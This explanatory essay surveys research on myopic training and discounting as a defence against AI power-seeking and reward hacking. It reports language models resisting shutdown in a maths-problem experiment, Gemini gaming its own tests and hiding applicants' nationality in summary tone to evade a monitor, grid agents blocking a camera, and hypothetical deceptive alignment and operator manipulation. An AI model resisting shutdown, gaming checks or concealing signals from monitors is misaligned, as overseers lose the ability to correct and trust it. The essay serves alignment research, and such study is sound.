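
Turner and colleagues argue from symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the right side contains a copy of everything on the left plus some further options. Whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards between matching states gives one that makes right better. Reward functions that favour the right are therefore at least as common as those that favour the left. The proof covers every γ from 0 to 1. At γ = 0, however, the agent compares only the rewards of the two states it could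 enter next. If all states draw their rewards from the same distribution, left and right are then equally likely to be the better choice.

They also define a state's power as the average, over many reward functions, of the best value an agent can get from there:

POWER = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of (best discounted value − the state's own reward)

The factor in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2 at every γ. A state where the agent can either stay or leave for one step and then return has a power of about 0.67 near γ = 0 and 0.58 near γ = 1. A patient agent gains less from the option to leave because it can spend only half its time in the other state. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that agents with a low γ might tend to gather short-term power and agents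 with a high γ long-term power. If so, a low γ would change the kind of power an agent seeks without necessarily stopping it from seeking power.

The result about shutdown covers only agents that maximise average reward, which Turner and colleagues treat as the case γ = 1. Such an agent cares only about where it ends up. Shutdown is a single place with no exit, and if there are several other places to end up, most reward functions make one of them better. In Pac-Man, for instance, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. For γ close to 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique from 2026, also notes that the inference about shutdown relies on a result without discounting.

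A small calculation suggests how the tendency to avoid being switched off might depend on γ. Suppose an agent can either enter an "off" state for good or walk down a corridor and then settle in the best of three rooms. Every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. If the corridor takes k steps, the agent avoids the off state for a share 0.5 + 0.25γᵏ of reward functions. With γ = 0.9, that is 72.5% for a one-step corridor and 53% for a 20-step corridor. An undiscounted agent with a ten-step lookahead avoids the off state exactly half the time in the 20-step case, because its lookahead ends before the rooms. A longer lookahead would raise this short-sighted agent's share to nearly 75% here, but the impatient agent's would stay at 53%.

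Counting reward functions doesn't tell us which one an agent will have, because designers don't choose goals at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues further that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how that agent will behave. The theorems also assume optimal behaviour in a finite, fully visible world. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results beyond optimal behaviour to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

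### Patience and the cost of resisting

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that, under certain conditions, more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether the button is pressed.

His example is an agent that discovers facts. To be useful, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. Suppose it doesn't care whether it shuts down after the first step or runs for a second step and finds nothing. Then it must prefer finding nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to finding 50 facts at the first and shutting down. So it would give up 50 facts to keep the button from being pressed. If it discounts by γ per step, it would give up to 101γ facts, which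 is about 91 at γ = 0.9 and 40 at γ = 0.4.

The argument also applies to an agent that prefers shutting down to carrying on, for example because every further step brings a penalty. Patience makes such an agent willing to accept a larger loss to get the button pressed.

Thornley defines patience by the trades an agent makes between earlier and later utility. By that definition, a short-sighted agent is impatient while its lookahead is short and becomes patient as it learns to look further. His trade-off therefore applies to both kinds of agent. But a short-sighted agent can become harder to shut down through an upgrade that nobody intended to affect its patience.

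The severity of the trade-off depends on two of his premises. He argues that an agent must be patient to be useful, but with Pitis's rewards even an agent with γ = 0 can follow a far-sighted plan. He also assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, and he suggests that dropping this assumption may offer a way out.

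Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions how much such theorems show about the danger from AI. His dog would rather eat something unpleasant it has found, but drops it when he asks. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running and still prefer to stop once someone asks it to. He also points out that a catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent that ordinarily wants to stay on might not want to when staying on would cause one. These are good reasons not to treat patience as sufficient for resistance, but they don't affect the narrower claim that, among agents that do want to stay on, the patient ones will give up more to do so.

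Resistance to shutdown doesn't require a long future, either. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2%, 0% and 72% respectively, and a team at Google DeepMind eliminated it in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. We can't tell from the experiment how the models discount, because they stood to gain only the completion of a task in the same session. Even an agent that cared about nothing beyond the session would have had a reason to resist.

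### A sealed room and a goal that ends with the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent whose goal ends with the episode. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types back replies and rewards between 0 and 1. It maximises the undiscounted sum of rewards in the current episode. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0.

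BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode's rewards are final, so gaining power outside can't raise those rewards. This is episodic myopia, and it involves neither impatience nor short-sightedness. BoMAI gives full weight to every reward in the episode, and it would have no reason to influence the consequences outside even if it could foresee them perfectly.

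BoMAI's goal gives it no reason to resist being switched off between episodes. But it would lose reward if the operator ended the current episode early by opening the door, so it has a reason to persuade the operator not to. Cohen and colleagues accept that it would seek power inside the room.

The harder problem is how BoMAI models its reward. It learns a model of the world from experience, and two models may fit that experience equally well. In one, its reward is the number the operator types, and in the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always been the same. But an agent that relied on the second model might try to trick the operator into starting a process that would change the stored number after the door opened. It would then be acting on the outside world, even though its goal still covered only the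 current episode.

Cohen and colleagues try to rule this out by giving BoMAI a bias against models that use a lot of memory to predict events within an episode. A model in which outside events can change the episode's rewards has to keep track of those events as well as the room, while a harmless model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. The probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models for good gets closer to 1 as the bias gets stronger.

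That guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The true world must be among the models BoMAI considers, which in practice means that it has to consider an enormous number of them.
- Every harmful model that predicts accurately enough must use more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world needs.
- The room must block every channel to the outside, and nobody may have tampered with the computer.

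The second assumption is the least secure. Cohen and colleagues support it with the finding that, among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. They present this as a proof of concept, and it is far from showing that every harmful model of the real world would be larger than a harmless one.

The guarantee also sets no date by which BoMAI becomes harmless. Early on, a human mentor often chooses BoMAI's actions, and BoMAI hands over control less often as it expects to learn less from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But the reward depends on convincing the operator, so BoMAI may offer a persuasive wrong answer if the operator can't spot the error. Nobody can run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the entire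 world many times over.

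## Agents that plan one step ahead while their reward carries the foresight

BoMAI may spend many steps of an episode winning over the operator. A designer can instead train an agent to optimize each action only for its immediate reward and still have it work towards distant goals. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe one way to do this in *MONA*, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They have in mind future AI systems whose strategies people can't understand well enough to evaluate.

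Under MONA, an action's score has two parts:

score = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a program, or a person helped by programs. What happens after the action does not affect its score. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest score, which amounts to training with γ = 0.

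The bus manager with γ = 0 never replaced an engine. Suppose an overseer now adds 4.81 to the reward for replacing a worn engine and 3.88 to the reward for keeping it, each figure being 0.9 times the best value obtainable from the next state. Replacing the engine scores −0.5 + 4.81 = 4.31 and keeping it scores 0.2 + 3.88 = 4.08, so the manager replaces it. A manager who planned with γ = 0.9 would calculate the same two totals, but here the overseer has done the planning and the manager only compares the results.

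Farquhar and colleagues prove that a myopic agent follows the best long-term policy if the approval for each action equals the best value obtainable after it. Pitis's rewards for γ = 0 had the same effect, but the utilities in them came from the agent's own preferences.

The overseer doesn't need to know the best plan. Suppose the overseer would never replace an engine, but knows exactly what that policy is worth, which is 3.45 at low mileage and 2 at high mileage. At γ = 0.9, replacing the worn engine then scores −0.5 + 3.11 = 2.61 and keeping it scores 0.2 + 1.8 = 2. The agent therefore replaces the engine and does better than the overseer would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on accurate values of the overseer's policy never does worse than that policy.

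### Why later rewards stop mattering

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. A multi-step hack needs at least two actions that earn the reward together but not separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such a hack because a reward at the second step also raises the value of the first. Under MONA, a reward at the second step affects only what the agent learns about that step. The program collects whole episodes, splits them into one-step episodes, adds the approvals and applies an ordinary learning update.

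Farquhar and colleagues express this in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if its action can change its score by affecting that thing. They prove that a MONA agent has this incentive over the present state, reward and approval, but not over later ones. An ordinary agent has it over everything up to the end of the episode.

If the agent has learned to pursue only its score, giving it a better model of the world won't lengthen its horizon, because the score doesn't include later rewards. But giving the overseer better foresight will make the agent's behaviour more far-sighted, even with γ still at 0.

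### Writing tests and then passing them

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in a two-step programming task. The model read a problem and wrote ten test cases, then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of Gemini rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The model could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests.

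The model learned to do this through ordinary training. After about 500 training steps, when the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, which increased the reward by 0.016. Later in training, the model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

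The MONA model received the same rewards, but the reward for the code didn't affect how it learned to write tests. It wrote more varied tests, including unusual cases, and sorted the list properly. Its measured reward was lower than the ordinary model's, yet its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times and confirmed that both models had tried the hack during training.

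The researchers made the model artificially weak at the start by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, because Gemini was already too good at such problems for MONA to teach it anything new. The MONA model's improvement at coding depends on this instruction, but the difference in hacking doesn't, because ordinary training led to the hack even without it.

### A loan decision with a hidden signal

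In another task, Gemini summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that the right decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's cash flow indicated the right decision only 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could reach 1.

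The ordinary model scored well above 0.4, although its penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It conveyed nationality through tone. For example, its summary described favourably the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little left to live on. Switching nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary model's reward, so its decisions did depend on them. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the switch made no difference to it. It gave up as much as 0.6 per application, which it could have earned only by using information that the designers wanted it to ignore.

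In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The ordinary model still left nationality out and conveyed it through tone. They suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before the training. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding the decision can distort the summary, but it doesn't show that the monitor caused the concealment.

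To check whether the hack really took two steps, the researchers gave the summaries to a copy of Gemini without the extra training. Early in training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the hack needed only a slanted summary. Later the trained model did better than the copy because it had learned both to write a signal into the summary and to read it.

### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, allows longer plans. The agent is meant to push only one of two boxes into a hole, but it earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box enter the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The approval comes from the values of a policy that pushes in exactly one box, so the overseer in effect already knows how to do the task.

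Farquhar and colleagues computed the best policy for lookaheads from one step to the full fifty. With a one-step lookahead and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box and stopped. Hacking became more common as the lookahead grew. Random errors in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable, but even with large errors, the agent performed well without hacking at some lookahead. Without approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all.

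They also trained neural networks on the task, ten times with each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) takes the final figures from the data they released. Agents with ordinary training hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while agents trained with MONA hacked in 0% and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Retraining with MONA also corrected an agent that had started out hacking every time, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the hack.

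Heath's new experiments replace the accurate approval with a learned one. One program estimates the probability that an action leads to the intended behaviour, another estimates the probability that it leads to hacking, and the approval is the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that seldom completes the task has little opportunity to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

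In one unsuccessful test, Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Ordinary training should have taught the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, but under both ordinary training and MONA they ended up bidding to their limits, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

### Approval that waits for the outcome

MONA can lose its benefit if the overseer waits to see an action's outcome before approving it. In a variant of the loan task, approval for each summary depended on the decision a fixed copy of Gemini made based on it. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the tone swayed the fixed copy.

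Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways for the overseer to arrive at an approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| What the overseer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Excludes plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on | Excludes plans whose merit the overseer can't see |
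| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward and not mention that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Waits for the real outcome and scores each action by it | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

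The main experiments used predictions of how useful an action would be, as in the second row. The ranking rests mostly on argument, and only the loan variant tests part of it. Setting γ = 0 guarantees little, because if the approval is the sum of the rewards that came later, as in the last row, the agent learns the same policy as it would from undiscounted training.

### A learned reward in place of an overseer

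Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, build later outcomes into the reward on purpose. They want an agent that earns the highest undiscounted total over an episode of known length, but common algorithms learn poorly when γ is close to 1. So they keep γ low and look for a substitute reward that leads the short-horizon learner to the highest total. In theory, this reward would do it:

substitute reward = reward + (1 − γ) × best total obtainable from the next state

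In their smallest example, an agent can go left for 0.5 now and 0.5 at the next step, or right for 0 now and 2 at the next step. If γ is below 1/3, it goes left. Under the substitute reward, going left earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and going right earns 0 + 2 = 2, so an agent with γ = 0 goes right. This reward has the same form as MONA's with ideal approval, although no overseer is involved.

They also worked out the substitute reward for a grid in which the agent receives −1 for each step until it reaches the far wall, except that steps in a central puddle give −0.5. An ordinary agent with γ below about 0.7 stays in the puddle and ends up with −11. The best route gives −6.5, and with the substitute reward even an agent with γ = 0 finds that route.

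The formula requires knowing the best totals in advance. For harder problems, the program learns the substitute reward by comparing runs. It adjusts this reward until runs with higher real totals also have higher discounted sums of substitute rewards.

Tessler and Mannor tested this on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and judged the results by the undiscounted total. Ordinary training did best with γ at about 0.99. With a lower γ, the robot was short-sighted. A higher γ is closer to the undiscounted total, but it made learning unstable and the results got worse. This limit depends on the algorithm and the task, since OpenAI Five trained successfully at about 0.9998.

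At γ = 0.99, the learned reward raised the average total from about 3,200 to about 3,400, but with only five runs per setting, this 6% gain is suggestive at best. The learned reward also helped at lower discount factors, though the results varied more from run to run as γ fell. It didn't fix the failure above 0.99, and it needed much more computation.

Learning from ranked runs relies on a guarantee that some substitute reward ranks all runs correctly, and this guarantee also fails at γ = 0. It holds for any higher γ because dividing the reward at step t by γᵗ cancels the discount. At γ = 0 only the first reward in a run counts, so two runs that begin alike get the same score even if one ends with a gain of 2 and the other with a loss of 1. A suitable reward can still make the best policy optimal at γ = 0, but it can't rank the inferior runs correctly.

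Reward Tweaking does not protect against reward hacking. If blocking a camera raises the total reward, the learned reward will favour blocking it, however low γ is.

### Starting from a guess

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, get their foresight from a heuristic, a rough guess at the value of each state. The guess can come from experts or from old data. The learner's discount factor falls from γ to λγ, where λ is a number from 0 to 1, and the reward becomes

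new reward = reward + (1 − λ)γ × average guess for the next state

At λ = 0 the learner looks only one step ahead, but it can still find the best policy if the guesses are exactly right. At λ = 1 the guesses have no effect and the learner faces the original problem. Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training, so the agent relies mostly on the guesses at first and gradually does more of the planning itself. If the guesses are all zero, the method is the same as using a low planning discount.

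The guesses can be inaccurate as long as they rank the states sensibly. In an example from Cheng and colleagues with ten states in a row, a learner with λ = 0.5 found the best policy when its guesses were the values of a policy that moves at random. The same learner did not find it when the guesses were the values of a short-sighted policy, even though that policy earns more from the starting state than random moves do.

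MONA resembles this method at λ = 0, with the overseer's approval as the guess. Cheng and colleagues want to speed up learning, so they hand the planning over to the agent as soon as it has enough experience. MONA never hands it over, because Farquhar and colleagues want to avoid long-term planning by the agent itself.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020, before MONA, that myopic training has no major benefit and isn't worth its drawbacks. To predict which actions an overseer will approve of, an agent may have to work out where each action leads, just as it would to maximise later rewards, so myopic training needn't produce myopic cognition.

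Ngo also pointed out that subtracting γ times the best score at the next step, as Pitis did, converts any approval score into an ordinary reward with the same best policy. In the bus example, this turns the score of 4.31 for replacing a worn engine back into −0.5, the original cost of a replacement.

Supporters of myopic training accept both points, but they argue that people are better at giving approval than at specifying rewards. A small mistake in a reward can lead an agent through many steps to a disaster, whereas a person would be unlikely to approve every step. The programming experiment gives this some support. Both models received the same flawed rewards, but only the one whose test-writing was trained on the reward for its code ended up cheating.

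Ngo thought that approval would either make the agent less competent or bring its long-term aims back. When an agent sends an email in ordinary training, the supervisor can wait for the answer before giving any reward, but in myopic training the supervisor has to decide at once whether the email was a good idea. That may be impossible for a novel strategy. A supervisor who wants a competent agent therefore has to approve actions they expect to turn out well. If the supervisor approves actions they expect to bring more berries, the agent learns to take those actions, which may include gathering resources and influence.

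Supporters answer that someone has to predict an action's long-term effects anyway, since nobody can wait a century to score it. They would rather have the overseer make these predictions than an agent that nobody has reason to trust yet. If the overseer has enough help from other AI systems, the agent could surpass people without surpassing the overseer. An overseer who saw the agent seizing power to collect berries could also withhold approval. Ngo replied that an attentive supervisor could just as well withhold a reward.

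One compromise is to let the episode finish and then have the supervisor approve or disapprove each action. Ngo objected that if the agent's actions gradually mislead the supervisor, the supervisor will approve all of them in hindsight. The loan variant supports his objection, since the hack returned when approval depended on a later decision. MONA avoids this by forbidding the overseer to look at outcomes, which leads to the loss of competence that Ngo predicted.

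Another proposal is to train the agent to give the answer the overseer would have given. Nobody then scores the agent's answers by their effects, so it gains nothing by manipulating the overseer. But an agent that imitates perfectly is only as good as the overseer, so if the overseer never replaces engines, the agent won't either.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss of competence under MONA with AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder, but later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect most hacks and correct the reward.

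### Hacks that fit into one step

MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money online by sending out malicious code. The developers penalise the agent whenever a scanner catches the code. Ordinary training could teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the later profit would reinforce the compression. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks it useful, and this holds even if the overseer has never considered the danger.

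MONA doesn't help against hacks that need only one step. For example, a model in the programming task can write code that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers, or a chatbot can tell users what they want to hear. The agent also has an incentive to make the overseer overrate its current action, because the overseer's approval is part of its score. It has more opportunity to do this if it is allowed to explain its plan before the overseer judges it.

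The protection therefore depends on the size of a step. A person may be able to check a single reply in a conversation, but not a step in which the agent writes and runs a large program. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately and that are well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable damage. They admit that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for strongly superhuman systems.

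A designer can also let the agent plan a few steps ahead instead of one. In a version of Camera Dropbox where blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent could plan further ahead without hacking. But designers won't usually know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

Even with steps of the right size, MONA only removes an incentive and doesn't determine what the agent learns. Language models first learn to predict text one word or word fragment at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. An agent might begin a hack by accident because its first step earns a high immediate reward. Earlier training might also have given the agent aims that lead it to hack, and one-step updates wouldn't necessarily remove them.

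## Agents trained to ignore later episodes that still act for them

MONA's training requires that later rewards not affect what the agent learns about a step. Setting γ to 0 doesn't always ensure this. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained agents that should have ignored everything after the present moment, but some still gave up immediate reward and got more later.

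News recommendation motivated the experiment. A program rewarded for predicting which articles people click can earn more reward by predicting better or by changing its readers, for instance by driving away the unpredictable ones. Changing the readers takes time to increase the reward, so a designer might hope to prevent it by making the program myopic. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it weren't there. They wanted to know which changes to training would make the learner respond to such an incentive.

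### A game against an earlier self

The test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent plays each round against its own choice from the previous round, which it can't see.

| Choice in the previous round | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
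|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1, so a planner that understood the game would cooperate at any γ above 0.5. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. At γ = 0 each round is in effect its own episode, and the agent should defect every time. Defecting counts as passing the test, because an agent that cooperates is giving up reward now to improve its later situation.

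Krueger and colleagues first trained agents using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with γ = 0. These agents almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. Every few rounds, it ranks the learners by their latest reward, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes their learning rates.

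With 100 or 1,000 learners and frequent selection, the agents often ended up cooperating. The rewards were unchanged, and each learner still used γ = 0 in its own updates.

### Why selection favours cooperators

REINFORCE compares actions after the agent's previous choice is already fixed. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 whatever that choice was, so REINFORCE favors defecting. Population-based training compares whole agents, and an agent's previous choice came from much the same policy as its present one. An agent that defects with probability p averages −p/2 per round, so agents that cooperate more tend to score higher, even if the comparison uses only one round.

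Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so the program replaces one of them with a copy of the defector. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, but the original defector earns −0.5 because it is playing against its own previous defection. If we keep following the same rules, both defectors soon earn −0.5, the program overwrites them with cooperators, and by the sixth round all five agents cooperate again.

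Selection can also favour cooperation just because it counts reward over a longer period than the learner's own updates do. To isolate this effect, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the last few rounds. Agents then learned to cooperate only if that total covered more than one round.

They found that habit could sustain cooperation without a second layer. Q-learning with γ = 0 estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. If the agent's previous choices were evenly split, these averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the agent would defect. But a run of defections earns −0.5 per round and a run of cooperation earns 0. Whenever the estimate for defecting becomes the higher one, the agent defects, receives a few rewards of −0.5 and goes back to cooperating.

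Q-learning can fail the test, but it doesn't do so by default. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and the pattern persisted in longer tests of 50,000 rounds. To get this result, the researchers gave the agent a false memory of having lost 0.5 by defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect.

### Moving the learners around

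Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage over its rivals. This reduced cooperation to close to its level without selection, except that groups of ten learners with selection after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. With Q-learning, no run ended with the learners mostly cooperating.

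The method failed in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. This extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%. Moving recommenders between copies of the simulation didn't noticeably reduce it, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies drift apart and need different recommendations.

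Recommendations change readers in the simulation by design, so it can't be used to estimate how often real systems do this. It does show that a designer can make the problem worse by adding a standard tool for improving accuracy.

### The stretch of time that training rewards

The section *Two concepts of an "episode"* in Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) uses these results to separate two meanings of the word. The intuitive episode is the unit the designer chooses to call an episode, such as a game of chess. The incentivized episode is the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions, and the designer has to examine the training process to find out what that period is.

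For example, suppose a developer creates 1,000 agents, has each play 100 games of StarCraft with ordinary training updates along the way, and keeps the agent that does best in the last game. If agents can do better in the last game by sacrificing reward in earlier ones, this procedure favours those that do, even if the developer calls each game an episode.

Carlsmith also considers why ordinary policy gradients don't have this effect. Each day, an agent can take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If yesterday's agent was generous, today's agent chooses between 11 and 10, and otherwise between 1 and 0. Either way, the update favours taking the 1. He wonders whether a surprisingly good day might reinforce whatever the agent does, including being generous. With a standard policy gradient, the inherited 10 adds noise to the updates but shouldn't bias them on average, because it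 is the same whichever action the agent takes today.

### The button

The agents in Krueger and colleagues' test didn't need to understand the game to end up cooperating. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Hubinger and Xu (2021) consider an agent that does understand its situation and wants only the reward for its current episode. The agent can press a button that gives +1 in this episode and −10 in the next.

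The researchers want an agent that reliably presses. Refraining means giving up reward now for more later. They fear this pattern in deceptive alignment, where an AI with other aims behaves well during training so that it can pursue those aims afterwards.

It seems that the myopic agent must press, because pressing gives it 1 more than refraining whatever the previous agent did. If the previous agent pressed, the current agent gets −9 by pressing and −10 by refraining. If the previous agent refrained, the current agent gets 1 by pressing and 0 by refraining. But if every agent presses, each one after the first gets −9. An agent that gave the next episode more than a tenth of the weight of its own would refrain.

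But the myopic agent may also consider that the previous agent was almost identical to itself and faced the same choice. It can then expect −9 if it presses, because the previous agent probably pressed too, and 0 if it refrains, because the previous agent probably refrained. So it refrains, even though it doesn't care about the next agent. Hubinger and Xu call this reasoning superrationality.

The agent doesn't have to be very sure that the previous agent made the same choice. If the probability that it did is p, pressing is worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10(1 − p), so refraining is better whenever p is above 0.55. The agent here notices by reasoning the same correlation that population-based training picked up.

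Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, and the agent can't change what the previous agent did, so the theory recommends pressing. Evidential decision theory also takes into account what the choice indicates about the previous agent, and recommends refraining.

### Can training change how a model reasons about its copies?

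*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment in which a language model, Kimi K2.6, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Two copies that cooperated got 1 each, and two that defected got 0. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. The program scored each answer by its average result against the other answers in a group of 16, and reinforced answers that beat the group's average. If half the group cooperates, a cooperator averages about −0.07 and a defector about 1.07, so training reinforces defection even though the copies would do better if they all cooperated than if they all defected.

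After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked directly. On a set of 130 related questions, 24 of its answers changed from supporting only the evidential theory to supporting only the causal one, while two changed the other way. Training can therefore weaken evidential reasoning, even in discussions that aren't about the game. But the training games were designed to produce the effect with few resources, and the researchers expect the pressure in more general multi-agent training to be weaker and noisier.

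Without such training, a capable model may well favour theories that recommend cooperating with copies. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose one such theory, functional decision theory, in 100 out of 100 answers. These answers are stated opinions and don't show what either model would do with a button.

Hubinger and Xu suggest building agents with a "dumb" decision theory, under which they always defect against copies of themselves and never switch to a cleverer theory. Causal decision theory fails the second condition, because an agent that follows it can foresee that changing its theory now would help it in some future situations. Demski (2019), in *Defining Myopia*, similarly requires that an agent be unable to bargain with itself at other times. Otherwise it will agree to trades that benefit it at each of those times, and it will stop being myopic in any useful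 sense.

### Not knowing which episode it is

The agent may also refrain because it doesn't know when it is acting. Hubinger and Xu change the problem so that pressing the button gives −10 to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability q to being one of those agents expects 1 − 10q from pressing, so it refrains if q is above 10%.

Suppose there are 1,200 steps and the agent has no idea which one it is in. The chance that it is past step 1,000 is one in six, so the expected penalty for pressing is about 1.67. That outweighs the gain of 1, and the agent doesn't press. With 1,100 steps, the chance would be one in eleven, and it would press. A designer could remove the uncertainty by telling the agent which step it is in, if the agent believed the designer.

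In this version, even an agent that follows causal decision theory would refrain from pressing, since it may be penalising itself. Ordinary training would initially encourage pressing, because it earns 1 without penalty in each of the first 1,000 steps. Hubinger and Xu are more concerned about an agent that can't tell training from deployment. If it sees a small chance of a very large benefit from being deployed, it might behave deceptively even though it cares only about the present.

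### What the agent is trying to get

So far we have assumed that the agent tries to maximise reward. Hubinger and Xu distinguish "reward", which the training environment gives the agent, from "utility", which the agent tries to maximise. An agent whose goal is to not press the button now would be perfectly myopic and would never press it, even though it would forgo a reward of 1 each time. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, much as Pitis could find rewards that made a far-sighted plan optimal at γ = 0. We therefore can't infer that an agent is safe from the fact that it is myopic.

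Agents can leave the button alone for quite different reasons, and new information would affect them differently.

| Why the agent refrains | What would make it press |
|---|---|
| It takes its choice as evidence of what the previous agent did | Learning what the previous agent did (if it follows evidential decision theory) |
| It thinks it may be one of the agents that the button penalises | Learning that it isn't |
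| It wants reward in later episodes | Learning that there are no later episodes |
| It wants the button left alone | None of these |

Only the agent that wants reward in later episodes has a goal that extends beyond the current episode. A designer who saw one of these agents refrain couldn't tell from that alone whether its goal was myopic.

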